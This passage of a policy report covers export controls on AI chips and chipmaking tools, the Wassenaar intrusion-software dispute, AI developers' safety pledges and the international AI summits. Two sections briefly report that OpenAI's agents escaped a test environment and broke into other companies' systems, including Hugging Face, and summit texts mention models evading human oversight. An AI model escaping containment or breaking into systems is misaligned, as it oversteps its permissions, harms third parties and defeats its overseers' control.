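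A firmer approach proposed in Congress, the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), would give allied governments a deadline to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, including on servicing machines already in Chinese factories. If they missed it, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' products. Supporters can point to the ASML case, where the Dutch took over a control that BIS had imposed on them. The drawback for the Dutch government was that another country controlled licensing for its most important company for a year. Using this approach repeatedly would also give foreign manufacturers a reason to stop using American parts in their machines, which would remove the basis for the American claim to jurisdiction.

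### The EU's own entries

The EU needed a different route because Article 17(1) of its Dual-Use Regulation ties the common control list to commitments that member states have accepted under export control regimes or treaties. For years, most people took these commitments to mean decisions made by the regimes themselves.

When a decision stalled, national governments could still act, because the regulation allows each to add its own controls for reasons of public security. The Netherlands did so for lithography, and France, Spain and Italy also adopted national controls. Helder warned that this risked a patchwork of rules inside the single market, where an exporter might need a licence in one member state but not in another.

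The Commission's white paper of January 2024 interprets "commitments" to include those a state accepts as a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, even if the Arrangement itself has decided nothing. The separate entries in the 2025 list, numbered from 500, are based on commitments of this kind, which the member states confirmed on 23 May that year. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission describes the later additions as commitments accepted "within the Wassenaar Arrangement", but the Arrangement only discussed them and did not adopt them. No court has had to rule on whether Article 17(1) allows this interpretation.

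Once the Commission has adopted an update, no single government can stop it. Parliament can object by a majority of its members and the Council by a qualified majority, and either can extend the two-month scrutiny period by two months. It is less clear whether one government could have delayed the commitments beforehand.

The member states accepted a further set on 15 April 2026, and the regulation that took effect on 20 November put them into law. The 2025 list had covered chips with a TPP of at least 6,000. The new one adds chips for data centres with a TPP of at least 1,600 but below 6,000, if their performance density is at least 5.92. According to National Law Review, it also adds:

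- tools that deposit molybdenum or ruthenium one atomic layer at a time;
- four types of equipment used alongside extreme ultraviolet lithography, for example to inspect the masks that carry the circuit pattern;
- two types of machine for cleaning single wafers;
- several items unrelated to chips, such as equipment for 3D-printing explosive devices and technology for gas turbine compressors.

One change instead loosened controls on quantum computing. Quantum computers stay on the list, but the general entry for technology used to develop or produce them no longer applies, and only some of their components keep a technology control.

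The EU's export ban on Russia also covered the new entries from the day they took effect, so blocking them in Vienna did not keep them out of the sanctions.

### Two Nvidia chips against the EU thresholds

Nvidia began selling the H100 in 2022 as its main chip for training AI models. After the October 2023 rule, it built the H20 for China, using a die of the same size with much of its computing power disabled. The table applies the formulas to Nvidia's published speeds and a die area of 814 square millimetres.

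| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 16-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | 989.5 | 148 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| EU test of 2025: TPP of at least 6,000 | Licence needed | Not caught |
| EU test added in 2026: TPP of 1,600 to 6,000, density of at least 5.92 | Already caught | Not caught |

The H100 is at more than two and a half times the older EU threshold. The H20 falls inside the TPP range of the new test but has only half the density needed to be controlled, so these entries do not require an EU exporter to get a licence for it. A chip with a die as large as the H20's reaches a density of 5.92 at a TPP of about 4,820, roughly double the H20's.

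That figure is very close to the American threshold of 4,800. The 2026 entry therefore brings the EU test almost level with the American one for large single-die chips, closing the gap for those with a TPP between 4,820 and 6,000. A chip spread over several dies has a larger total area and a lower density, and could still fall in the gap.

The H20 also shows how closely a company can design a chip to a threshold. Its TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the lower American category begins for chips of its density. Washington later restricted it by other means. Neither TPP nor density accounts for memory, and the H20's memory delivers 4 terabytes per second, against about 3.35 for the original H100. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model, so the H20 is much better at this than its TPP suggests.

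The EU chip entries have a modest effect of their own because Europe makes few such chips and mostly handles machines that contain them. The equipment entries matter more because European firms are among the few that can supply it.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

By 2025, Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips were renting computing time on them from data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. BIS released a rule against this practice on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later.

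An exporter now needs a licence to send AI chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other states under an American arms embargo. The limit applies to the chips' combined TPP, so 758 H100s exceed it, as do 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips, which have the same TPP as H100s and would total about 32 million. BIS counts linked data centres together, so splitting the work among several sites that operate as one does not avoid the licence requirement.

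The seller must find out who its customer's customers are and who owns them. If a data centre will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the Chinese use. The rule also applies after delivery, so a data centre that later rents its chips to a Chinese company above the threshold needs a licence too. Data centres already doing so had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Computing used only to recommend products or content is exempt if the exporter reports it.

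A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil unless the customer is American-owned, in which case the supplier files monthly reports. This brings the number of countries subject to licensing to about 45, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). BIS also removed the Diffusion Rule's tiers and its control on model weights. It kept the power to license foreign-made chips worldwide, as National Law Review (2026) notes.

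The 12 million TPP threshold is less than half the 26.9 million that the Diffusion Rule let a customer buy each year without a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that more companies will probably reach it. The comparison is loose because the old figure applied to purchases by anyone in a quota country, while the new one applies only to computing sold to Chinese and other restricted companies. A Malaysian bank that runs its own data centre would be better off under this part of the new rule, though it now needs a licence for the chips.

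The rule's legal basis is uncertain. It departs from BIS's earlier advice on cloud services, and BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it clear authority over such services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law. BIS now also says its 2023 rule already covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power, and it has invited violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims contestable. Because the rule concerns exports, it does not cover Chinese companies that rent the same chips in US data centres.

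### What the parallel controls gain

Controls agreed or imposed outside the Wassenaar Arrangement have taken effect faster than Wassenaar decisions, which take almost a year to reach the EU list. The American remote-access rule was in force three days after its release. Japan's controls took effect less than four months after they were announced, and the Netherlands' about six months after. The EU took less than six months to turn the commitments of May 2025 into law, and about seven months for those of April 2026.

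Controls have come most slowly where several governments had to act. BIS adopted the density test in 2023, and the EU followed three years later. By then Nvidia had replaced the H100 with the B200, which has more than twice the TPP.

The controls have also restricted trade that Wassenaar probably never would have. No Wassenaar agreement could have allowed sales of a chip to Germany while refusing the same chip to a Chinese company in Malaysia. People who think the end user matters more than the item will see this as the main advantage of acting alone.

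### Where the controls diverge

American controls target China and a few other states, while the Dutch, Japanese and EU rules are formally neutral about destination. Two countries that control the same machine can therefore make different licensing decisions about the same customer. A Dutch official may weigh the risk of military use in a particular factory, whereas American policy also aims to preserve a technological lead.

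American policy has also changed. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going to China. Ten months later, BIS tightened the rules for Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries. A government that had copied American policy in early 2025 would have adopted country quotas that Washington soon abandoned.

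These reversals weaken the case for alignment. A statute such as the MATCH Act would not prevent them, because it would bind allies more tightly than it would bind the administration that issues the licences.

### What third countries object to

Singapore signed Pax Silica with the first group, and eleven months later it was on the list of five countries with a high risk of diversion. Its ministries replied that they were seeking "trusted access" for Singapore companies, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to 'carefully' study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. They did not dispute that diversion happens. The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed is accused of passing restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, so the American worry has some basis. But the licence requirement applies to every buyer in the country that is not American-owned.

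That exemption may be the hardest part to defend as a security measure. An American cloud company in Johor can receive chips by filing a monthly report, while a Malaysian competitor nearby needs a licence for the same chips. American ownership might make diversion less likely and does make enforcement easier, but the exemption also gives American firms an advantage in a growing market.

Malaysia has objected to only some of the limits on chips. Its second finance minister said on 25 November that the country would comply with the American curbs, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that the curbs could take 0.19 percentage points off growth in 2027 if they disrupted data centres for six months and delayed a quarter of construction. On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia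 accepted an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States. He would not accept limits on Chinese or other companies that invest in Malaysia to make chips for their own markets, The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports. The condition he described concerns chips leaving Malaysia, while the published rule mostly concerns AI chips arriving there. Either the talks have gone beyond the rule or the two sides describe it differently.

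China objects to the reach of American law. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the November rule "long-arm jurisdiction" that interferes in China's trade with other countries. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule went against understandings between the two leaders, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Some American partners have a milder version of the same complaint. Israel-based designers of advanced chips, for example, cannot qualify for the "authorized" status open to designers in many allied countries, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has approved them individually, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

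After the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft paper from the University of Surrey, concludes that a producing state can withdraw access within days, whatever its alliances, and advises smaller states to negotiate guarantees. Chips already delivered used to be safer from such a withdrawal because they stayed in place. The November rule reduces that difference, since a data centre can now need an American licence for chips it has owned for years.

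### Why this is not multilateral agreement

Some of the parallel controls come close to a common list. The EU, Britain, Japan and others have adopted quantum and chipmaking entries with similar wording, largely because their experts had worked on it together in Vienna. SIPRI's concern about the shared evaluation of technology therefore applies more to the next set of items than to these. If governments stop bringing serious proposals to Vienna, they will have no common draft to copy for those items.

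Wassenaar's duty to report a sale that another member has refused covers only items on the common lists. If the Netherlands and Japan controlled an item only on their national lists, the Dutch government could approve a sale that Japan had refused without reporting it, unless the two had privately agreed otherwise. Either government could also repeal its control at any time without consulting the other, as the United States did with its quotas.

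The countries most affected by the November rule had no forum to contest it before it took effect. BIS opened a 60-day public comment period the day the rule came into force, and Malaysia and Singapore are negotiating separately with Washington.

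## How chipmakers and AI developers have shaped the talks

Companies can formally object to a new American export rule during its public comment period. In 2015, companies used this process to stop the United States from carrying out a control it had already agreed on with the 40 other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

### The control on intrusion software

The Arab Spring of 2011 revealed that governments had used Western surveillance software to spy on dissidents. In 2013 Britain and France got the other Wassenaar members to control equipment for monitoring internet traffic and one kind of spyware, according to Hinck's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018). Police and intelligence agencies plant this kind of spyware, also called a "state trojan", on a particular person's device, according to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar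 Agreements* (2015).

Hinck writes that members defined "intrusion software" as software built or adapted specifically to escape monitoring tools or get past a device's protections, and which either extracts data from a device or changes a program's normal path to make it follow outside instructions. Vendors such as the Italian company Hacking Team sold customers a kit for running the spyware, so members put the licence requirement on the kit. They controlled systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, along with the technology needed to develop it.

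Defenders do much of the same work as attackers. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. An exploit commonly gets past a protective measure and makes a program follow outside instructions, so it can meet both parts of the definition of intrusion software. The know-how behind it could then count as technology for developing such software.

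In May 2015 the United States published a draft rule to put the control into national law. The draft, BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, and it covered penetration-testing products, which companies use to look for weak points in their own networks. BIS would normally refuse a licence for anything with a rootkit, which gives an intruder administrator-level access, or a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw that nobody has yet patched. A researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's product could have needed a licence to send that company the proof. Harley Geiger of the security company Rapid7 said getting one could take months (Abdollah, 2016, *US fails to renegotiate arms control rule for hacking tools*).

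BIS received almost 300 comments, according to its *Information Security Controls* (2021). Some objected only to the American draft. The digital rights group EFF (2015) pointed out that Britain had put the same Wassenaar entry into law without controlling exploits or vulnerability reports. Others objected to the Wassenaar text itself. The security companies Symantec and FireEye said that its definition also covered ordinary protective products, because they hook into other programs and modify their code. BIS could have corrected its own draft, but changing the definition required the consent of all 41 Wassenaar members.

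Rights groups that wanted controls on spyware shared many of these objections, which made the companies' case harder to dismiss as self-interest. In joint comments with other groups, EFF documented the abuses that spyware exports had made possible and asked BIS to narrow the control. Privacy International found that the draft lacked clear protection for research. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told BIS that the rule would directly affect his work.

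BIS withdrew the draft. In March 2016 the Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, announced by letter that the United States would try to have the intrusion-software controls removed at Wassenaar, which Learn Export Compliance describes as a commitment to seek their complete deletion. Deleting an entry requires consensus, just as adding one does. The American delegation to the December 2016 plenary included two industry advisers, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security and Iain Mulholland of VMware, but it failed to persuade the other members. The objectors and their reasons are not public. EU states had been applying the controls since 2015 and may have seen less need to change them.

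Members agreed in 2016 to aim the control at software for the "command and control" of malware, according to Moussouris, although BIS dates that wording to the changes published in December 2017. Jim Langevin, a congressman who had led opposition to the draft, called the 2016 changes "simply insufficient" (Defense Daily, 2016). In 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, as well as products limited to basic software updates. They did not change the definition itself, and Hinck thought it might still cover legitimate security tools.

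The United States put the amended control into its own law in an October 2021 rule, almost eight years after the plenary that adopted it. BIS also created a licence exception for most destinations. American exporters made 980 shipments in 2020 under the existing codes that the rule affected, and BIS counted 120 that would have needed a licence application.

All 41 governments, including the American one, had agreed to the 2013 text, apparently without foreseeing how security companies would read it. The companies' complaints were largely right, since the members later exempted the activities in question. But the dispute left exporters in member countries under different rules for years. European companies needed a licence under this entry and American ones did not, although encryption controls already covered many of the American products. Reports of European companies selling surveillance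 tools to Middle Eastern governments also continued after the EU had listed the tools, so the control had not ended the trade that prompted it.

### H20 and H200 sales to China

In the intrusion-software case, companies persuaded their own government to reopen an agreement. Nvidia also persuaded the US government to let it sell chips to China, but the Chinese government did not want most of them.

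In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, the chip it had designed to stay under the American thresholds. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the White House, and in July the company said that officials had promised to grant licences. In August Trump announced that, as a condition, Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales.

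The arrangement's legal basis was weak, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids charging fees for licences. Fortune (2025) reports that later that month Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had still not published a regulation setting out the payment. Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s that quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved.

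China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "back doors" in its H20 chip, and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia denied the allegation. It sold only about $50 million worth of H20s, a fortieth of the low end of its estimate, in the quarter covered by its November 2025 earnings call, according to VectorShift's summary of the call.

In December 2025 Trump said that he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. It has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times the H20's, and more memory. BIS moved to case-by-case review in January 2026 and attached several conditions, which Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists:

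- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers for use at home.
- The sales may not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- Chinese buyers must follow compliance procedures, including screening.

The US government also collects a 25 percent tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they would not normally pass through the United States on their way to China. Sending them to the United States for testing makes them imports, which the government can tax without the constitutional problem raised by the 15 percent payment.

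By the time Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but none had received any, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. By November, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), citing Reuters. Even the small deliveries matter to an individual developer, because 10,000 H200s have about five times the combined total processing performance (TPP) of the chips DeepSeek said it used to train its V3 model.

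On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China but did not explain why. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper-generation products, including the H200, to China in the previous quarter. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

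Accounts differ on who made the H200 deal. Reuters calls it an agreement that Washington and Beijing negotiated, while Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) credits Huang and Trump. Beijing's refusal to admit most of the chips fits the second account better. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* attributes the H200 approval partly to Huang's personal relationship with Trump, but Huang never won approval to sell Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China. He left Nvidia the week before Kress's announcement.

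### Do the controls hand the market to Huawei?

Huang argues that Chinese companies will buy AI chips whatever Washington does. If they cannot buy Nvidia's, they will buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei money for research. Chinese programmers will also write software for Huawei's chips instead of for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and Huawei can later offer chips and software together in other countries. In April 2026 Huang called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, made a similar case in January, saying controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

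Critics reply that SMIC can make only a limited number of chips for Huawei, which would sell them all anyway. Kessler himself told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If manufacturing is the limit, an H200 sold to a Chinese company takes little business from Huawei and adds to China's computing power. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called the sales dangerous and a threat to the American lead in AI.

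The best evidence for Huang's side is Nvidia's own loss of business. He said in 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to about half and then, by October, to nothing. The figures come from a company with an interest in the dispute, but the decline is not in doubt.

After Washington relented, Beijing kept the chips out to reduce its dependence on American technology. This weakens Huang's argument, because it shows that American controls are not the only thing pushing Chinese buyers towards Huawei. Chinese plans to replace foreign chips are also older than the controls of 2022. In Huang's defence, the controls probably hardened those plans by showing Chinese companies that Washington could cut off their supply at any time. But if so, loosening the controls does little to win the market back.

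Nvidia has also grown without China. It reported that revenue more than doubled in a year to $96.2 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026, and its forecast for the next quarter assumed no sales of data-centre computing products to China. Huang estimates the Chinese opportunity at about $50 billion a year, roughly an eighth of Nvidia's annual revenue at the July quarter's rate. Nvidia would like those sales but does not need them to pay for research.

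So far the evidence supports the critics' view of the next few years. Huang's longer-term claim, that Huawei's chips will become a standard outside China, is unresolved. Kessler's production figure is from 2025, and if Huawei's output grows enough to meet Chinese demand, each Nvidia chip sold there would displace one of Huawei's.

### ASML

ASML has made the same argument about chipmaking machines. In January 2023 its chief executive, Peter Wennink, predicted that China would eventually build the machines it could not buy. His successor, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2024 that the push for restrictions seemed increasingly driven by economics and was getting harder to defend as a matter of national security.

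China matters more to ASML than to Nvidia. ASML's Chinese business kept growing after the Dutch controls took effect in 2023. China's share of ASML's system sales reached 41 percent in 2024 and was still about a third in 2025, though the company expected it to fall to around a fifth in 2026.

However, while an H200 might displace a Huawei chip, an immersion lithography machine can help SMIC make Huawei's chips for decades if someone services it. SMIC has used such machines to make Huawei's advanced processors. In that sense, ASML's sales have helped build up the competitor that Nvidia warns about, and a government persuaded by Huang would have a reason to restrict ASML more.

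Wennink's prediction has partly come true. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which generated the light but had not yet produced working chips. SMIC had ordered an extreme ultraviolet machine from ASML about seven years earlier. The controls have evidently not stopped China from trying to build its own, but they have delayed it by years.

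ASML did not prevent the Dutch export controls, which at first covered only its more advanced immersion machines. It is not publicly known how far its lobbying explains that limit. There is clearer evidence of its influence on the Dutch government, which promised €2.5 billion for the region around Eindhoven in March 2024 after the company had raised the possibility of expanding abroad.

### What AI developers promised at Seoul

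Nvidia and ASML mostly want governments to restrict them less. Several leading AI developers have asked for more government involvement, at least on safety, and have made voluntary promises.

The first international set of such promises came at the Seoul summit in May 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

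Taken literally, that is a strong promise, but each company sets its own thresholds and can rewrite them, and no government checks whether it keeps to them. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025, and by that March the evaluation organisation METR counted twelve companies that had published one. The commitments did give legislators something to copy. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

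### "Pacing the Frontier" and the prisoner's dilemma

On 28 July 2026 employees of AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories wanted the means to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, not an immediate slowdown, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

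A copy of the statement's first-day list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By early August there were 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, according to Willison (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, as did staff at smaller developers such as Thinking Machines. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Neither the signatures nor the endorsements oblige signatories or their employers to do anything.

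The companies have turned to governments because none of them can slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma. Two laboratories may both prefer a slower race, but each does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it takes the lead if the rival slows down and avoids falling behind if the rival does not. Both therefore race and end up with an outcome they like less. An agreement could prevent this, but only if each could check that the other was keeping it. American competitors that agreed among themselves to hold back products could also face antitrust problems, which is another reason to want the government involved.

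The argument is convenient for the companies because it lets them favour a slowdown in principle while they keep racing. But it is too strong as a description of what they do. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its own model training without waiting for anyone else. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the industry might "have to pace the rate of AI development". A company can evidently pause for a short time after a serious enough incident. A slowdown of a year or more would cost it much more, so the dilemma better describes that case.

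### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, two months after the statement, Trump and six executives signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

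The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and to make sure the models do not break into other systems. They also agreed to have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the arrangement. The companies say they will fix any problems the audits find, but they did not commit to delaying a model or stopping training, even if an auditor finds a serious problem. In this respect the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments.

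Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duty, common auditor or single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. The companies will work out standards among themselves in regular meetings, which gives them a large say in what the auditors check. A company that falsely claimed to comply might face a case for deceiving consumers or investors, but openly withdrawing would break no law. The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

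The accord has since gained deadlines, which make it easier for outsiders to notice a broken promise. After meeting officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by that January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

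The government has moved very little on the request in "Pacing the Frontier". Trump rejects calls for a slowdown because he thinks the United States must keep its lead over China. The companies make a similar argument about rival laboratories. The accord covers only American companies, so a signatory that wanted to slow down would still have to worry about DeepSeek and Alibaba.

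## The AI summits and the United Nations dialogue on AI

An agreement that restricted both American and Chinese AI laboratories would need the consent of both governments. They have endorsed the same text at two of the four international AI summits, at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and in New Delhi in February 2026, and neither text limits what a laboratory may build. China did not endorse the documents from Seoul in 2024, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement in 2025.

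| Summit | Text | Endorsed by | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | 58 countries | No | No | Yes |
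| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 86 countries and 2 organisations; later 91 in all | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain convened the first summit to identify next steps for the safe development of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants recognised that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of human control. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

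They committed mainly to research. They resolved to identify the risks they shared, build a common scientific understanding of them and support an international network of safety researchers. Each country would make its own policies in light of that work. They mentioned codes of conduct and risk classifications only as steps that might help "where appropriate", and they did not mention chips.

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had invited China despite objections in his own party, and China's endorsement gave the declaration much of its weight. But China did not take part in the talks about particular models. On the second day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to discuss how governments and developers could work together on testing new models, as the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records.

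The same ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* in May 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States (UK Government, 2024). As the title indicates, the leaders now put innovation and inclusion alongside safety.

Ministers from a wider group met the next day. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) counts 27 countries and the EU as signatories of their statement. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists them. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but are missing from this list, and Mexico and New Zealand are new. China took part in the meeting but did not sign,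 and it gave no public reason. It may have seen little point in joining a process that a group of American allies had already shaped.

The ministers' statement came closer to setting a limit than anything else the summits have produced. Ministers agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer reduced them, for example if the model could substantially help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, or could evade human oversight. They meant to have proposals ready for the next summit. At the same time, sixteen companies promised to set their own thresholds.

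### Paris and New Delhi

France renamed the next meeting the AI Action Summit and chaired it with India. The main statement addressed open and ethical AI, narrowing digital divides and the technology's energy use, but left out the common thresholds. President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of mostly private investment in AI in France. According to Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, 58 countries endorsed the statement, including China and India.

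The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and he warned other governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian states. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and dealt too little with national security. Some critics suspected that Britain was following Washington, which Downing Street denied. But the complaint fits Britain's position since Bletchley, where it had put security risks first.

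The organisers of India's AI Impact Summit expected to publish its declaration on Friday 20 February, but it came out late on Saturday, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) lists 86 countries and two international organisations as the first endorsers, which explains why other outlets reported "88 countries". The Indian government information service Vikaspedia gives a later total of 91 in *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

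*AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists the declaration's seven pillars, which include wider access to AI resources, trusted systems, economic growth, science and skills. The endorsers made no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah, though they pointed to voluntary schemes such as pooling research capacity across countries. Russia was among the endorsers, according to ThePrint (2026). It has vetoed chip and quantum entries at Wassenaar but evidently found nothing objectionable in this declaration.

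On the Friday, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). By the next day his government had endorsed a global declaration on AI. The two positions are compatible because the declaration contains no governance mechanism and its endorsers stressed respect for national sovereignty.

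Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, according to CEPA's *AI Summitry Growth Beats Safety*.

### Loss of purpose or price of participation

Many people who work on AI safety think the summits lost their purpose after Seoul. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called Paris a missed opportunity. The summit texts support this view. At Bletchley, governments wanted safe AI to avoid a possible catastrophe, while in New Delhi they described secure AI as a foundation for public trust and economic benefits. The planned thresholds disappeared without any government having to vote against them. Models became much more capable in the meantime, and five months after New Delhi, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

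The other reading is that governments changed the agenda to bring in more countries. A state with no advanced AI company can do little about a model that escapes control in California, but it can improve its electricity supply, skills and computing power. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions in a wide consultation before its own meeting in July 2026. Governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). An agenda set by governments from every region would therefore probably resemble New Delhi's more than Bletchley's.

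That explains why development was added, but not why catastrophic risk lost its place. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all endorsed the Bletchley text, which included both a warning about catastrophe and a paragraph on the digital divide. The hosts' interests and the change of government in Washington seem to have mattered more. France and India both wanted investment, and according to Fortune's headline, the New Delhi week brought a $200 billion boost. The Trump administration treated talk of existential risk as ideology.

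Critics sometimes overstate what governments agreed to at Bletchley. No government took on an obligation there that it later dropped. The only concrete work that governments abandoned at the summits was the plan for common thresholds, and nobody knows whether 27 governments would have agreed on them.

### The safety report and the institutes

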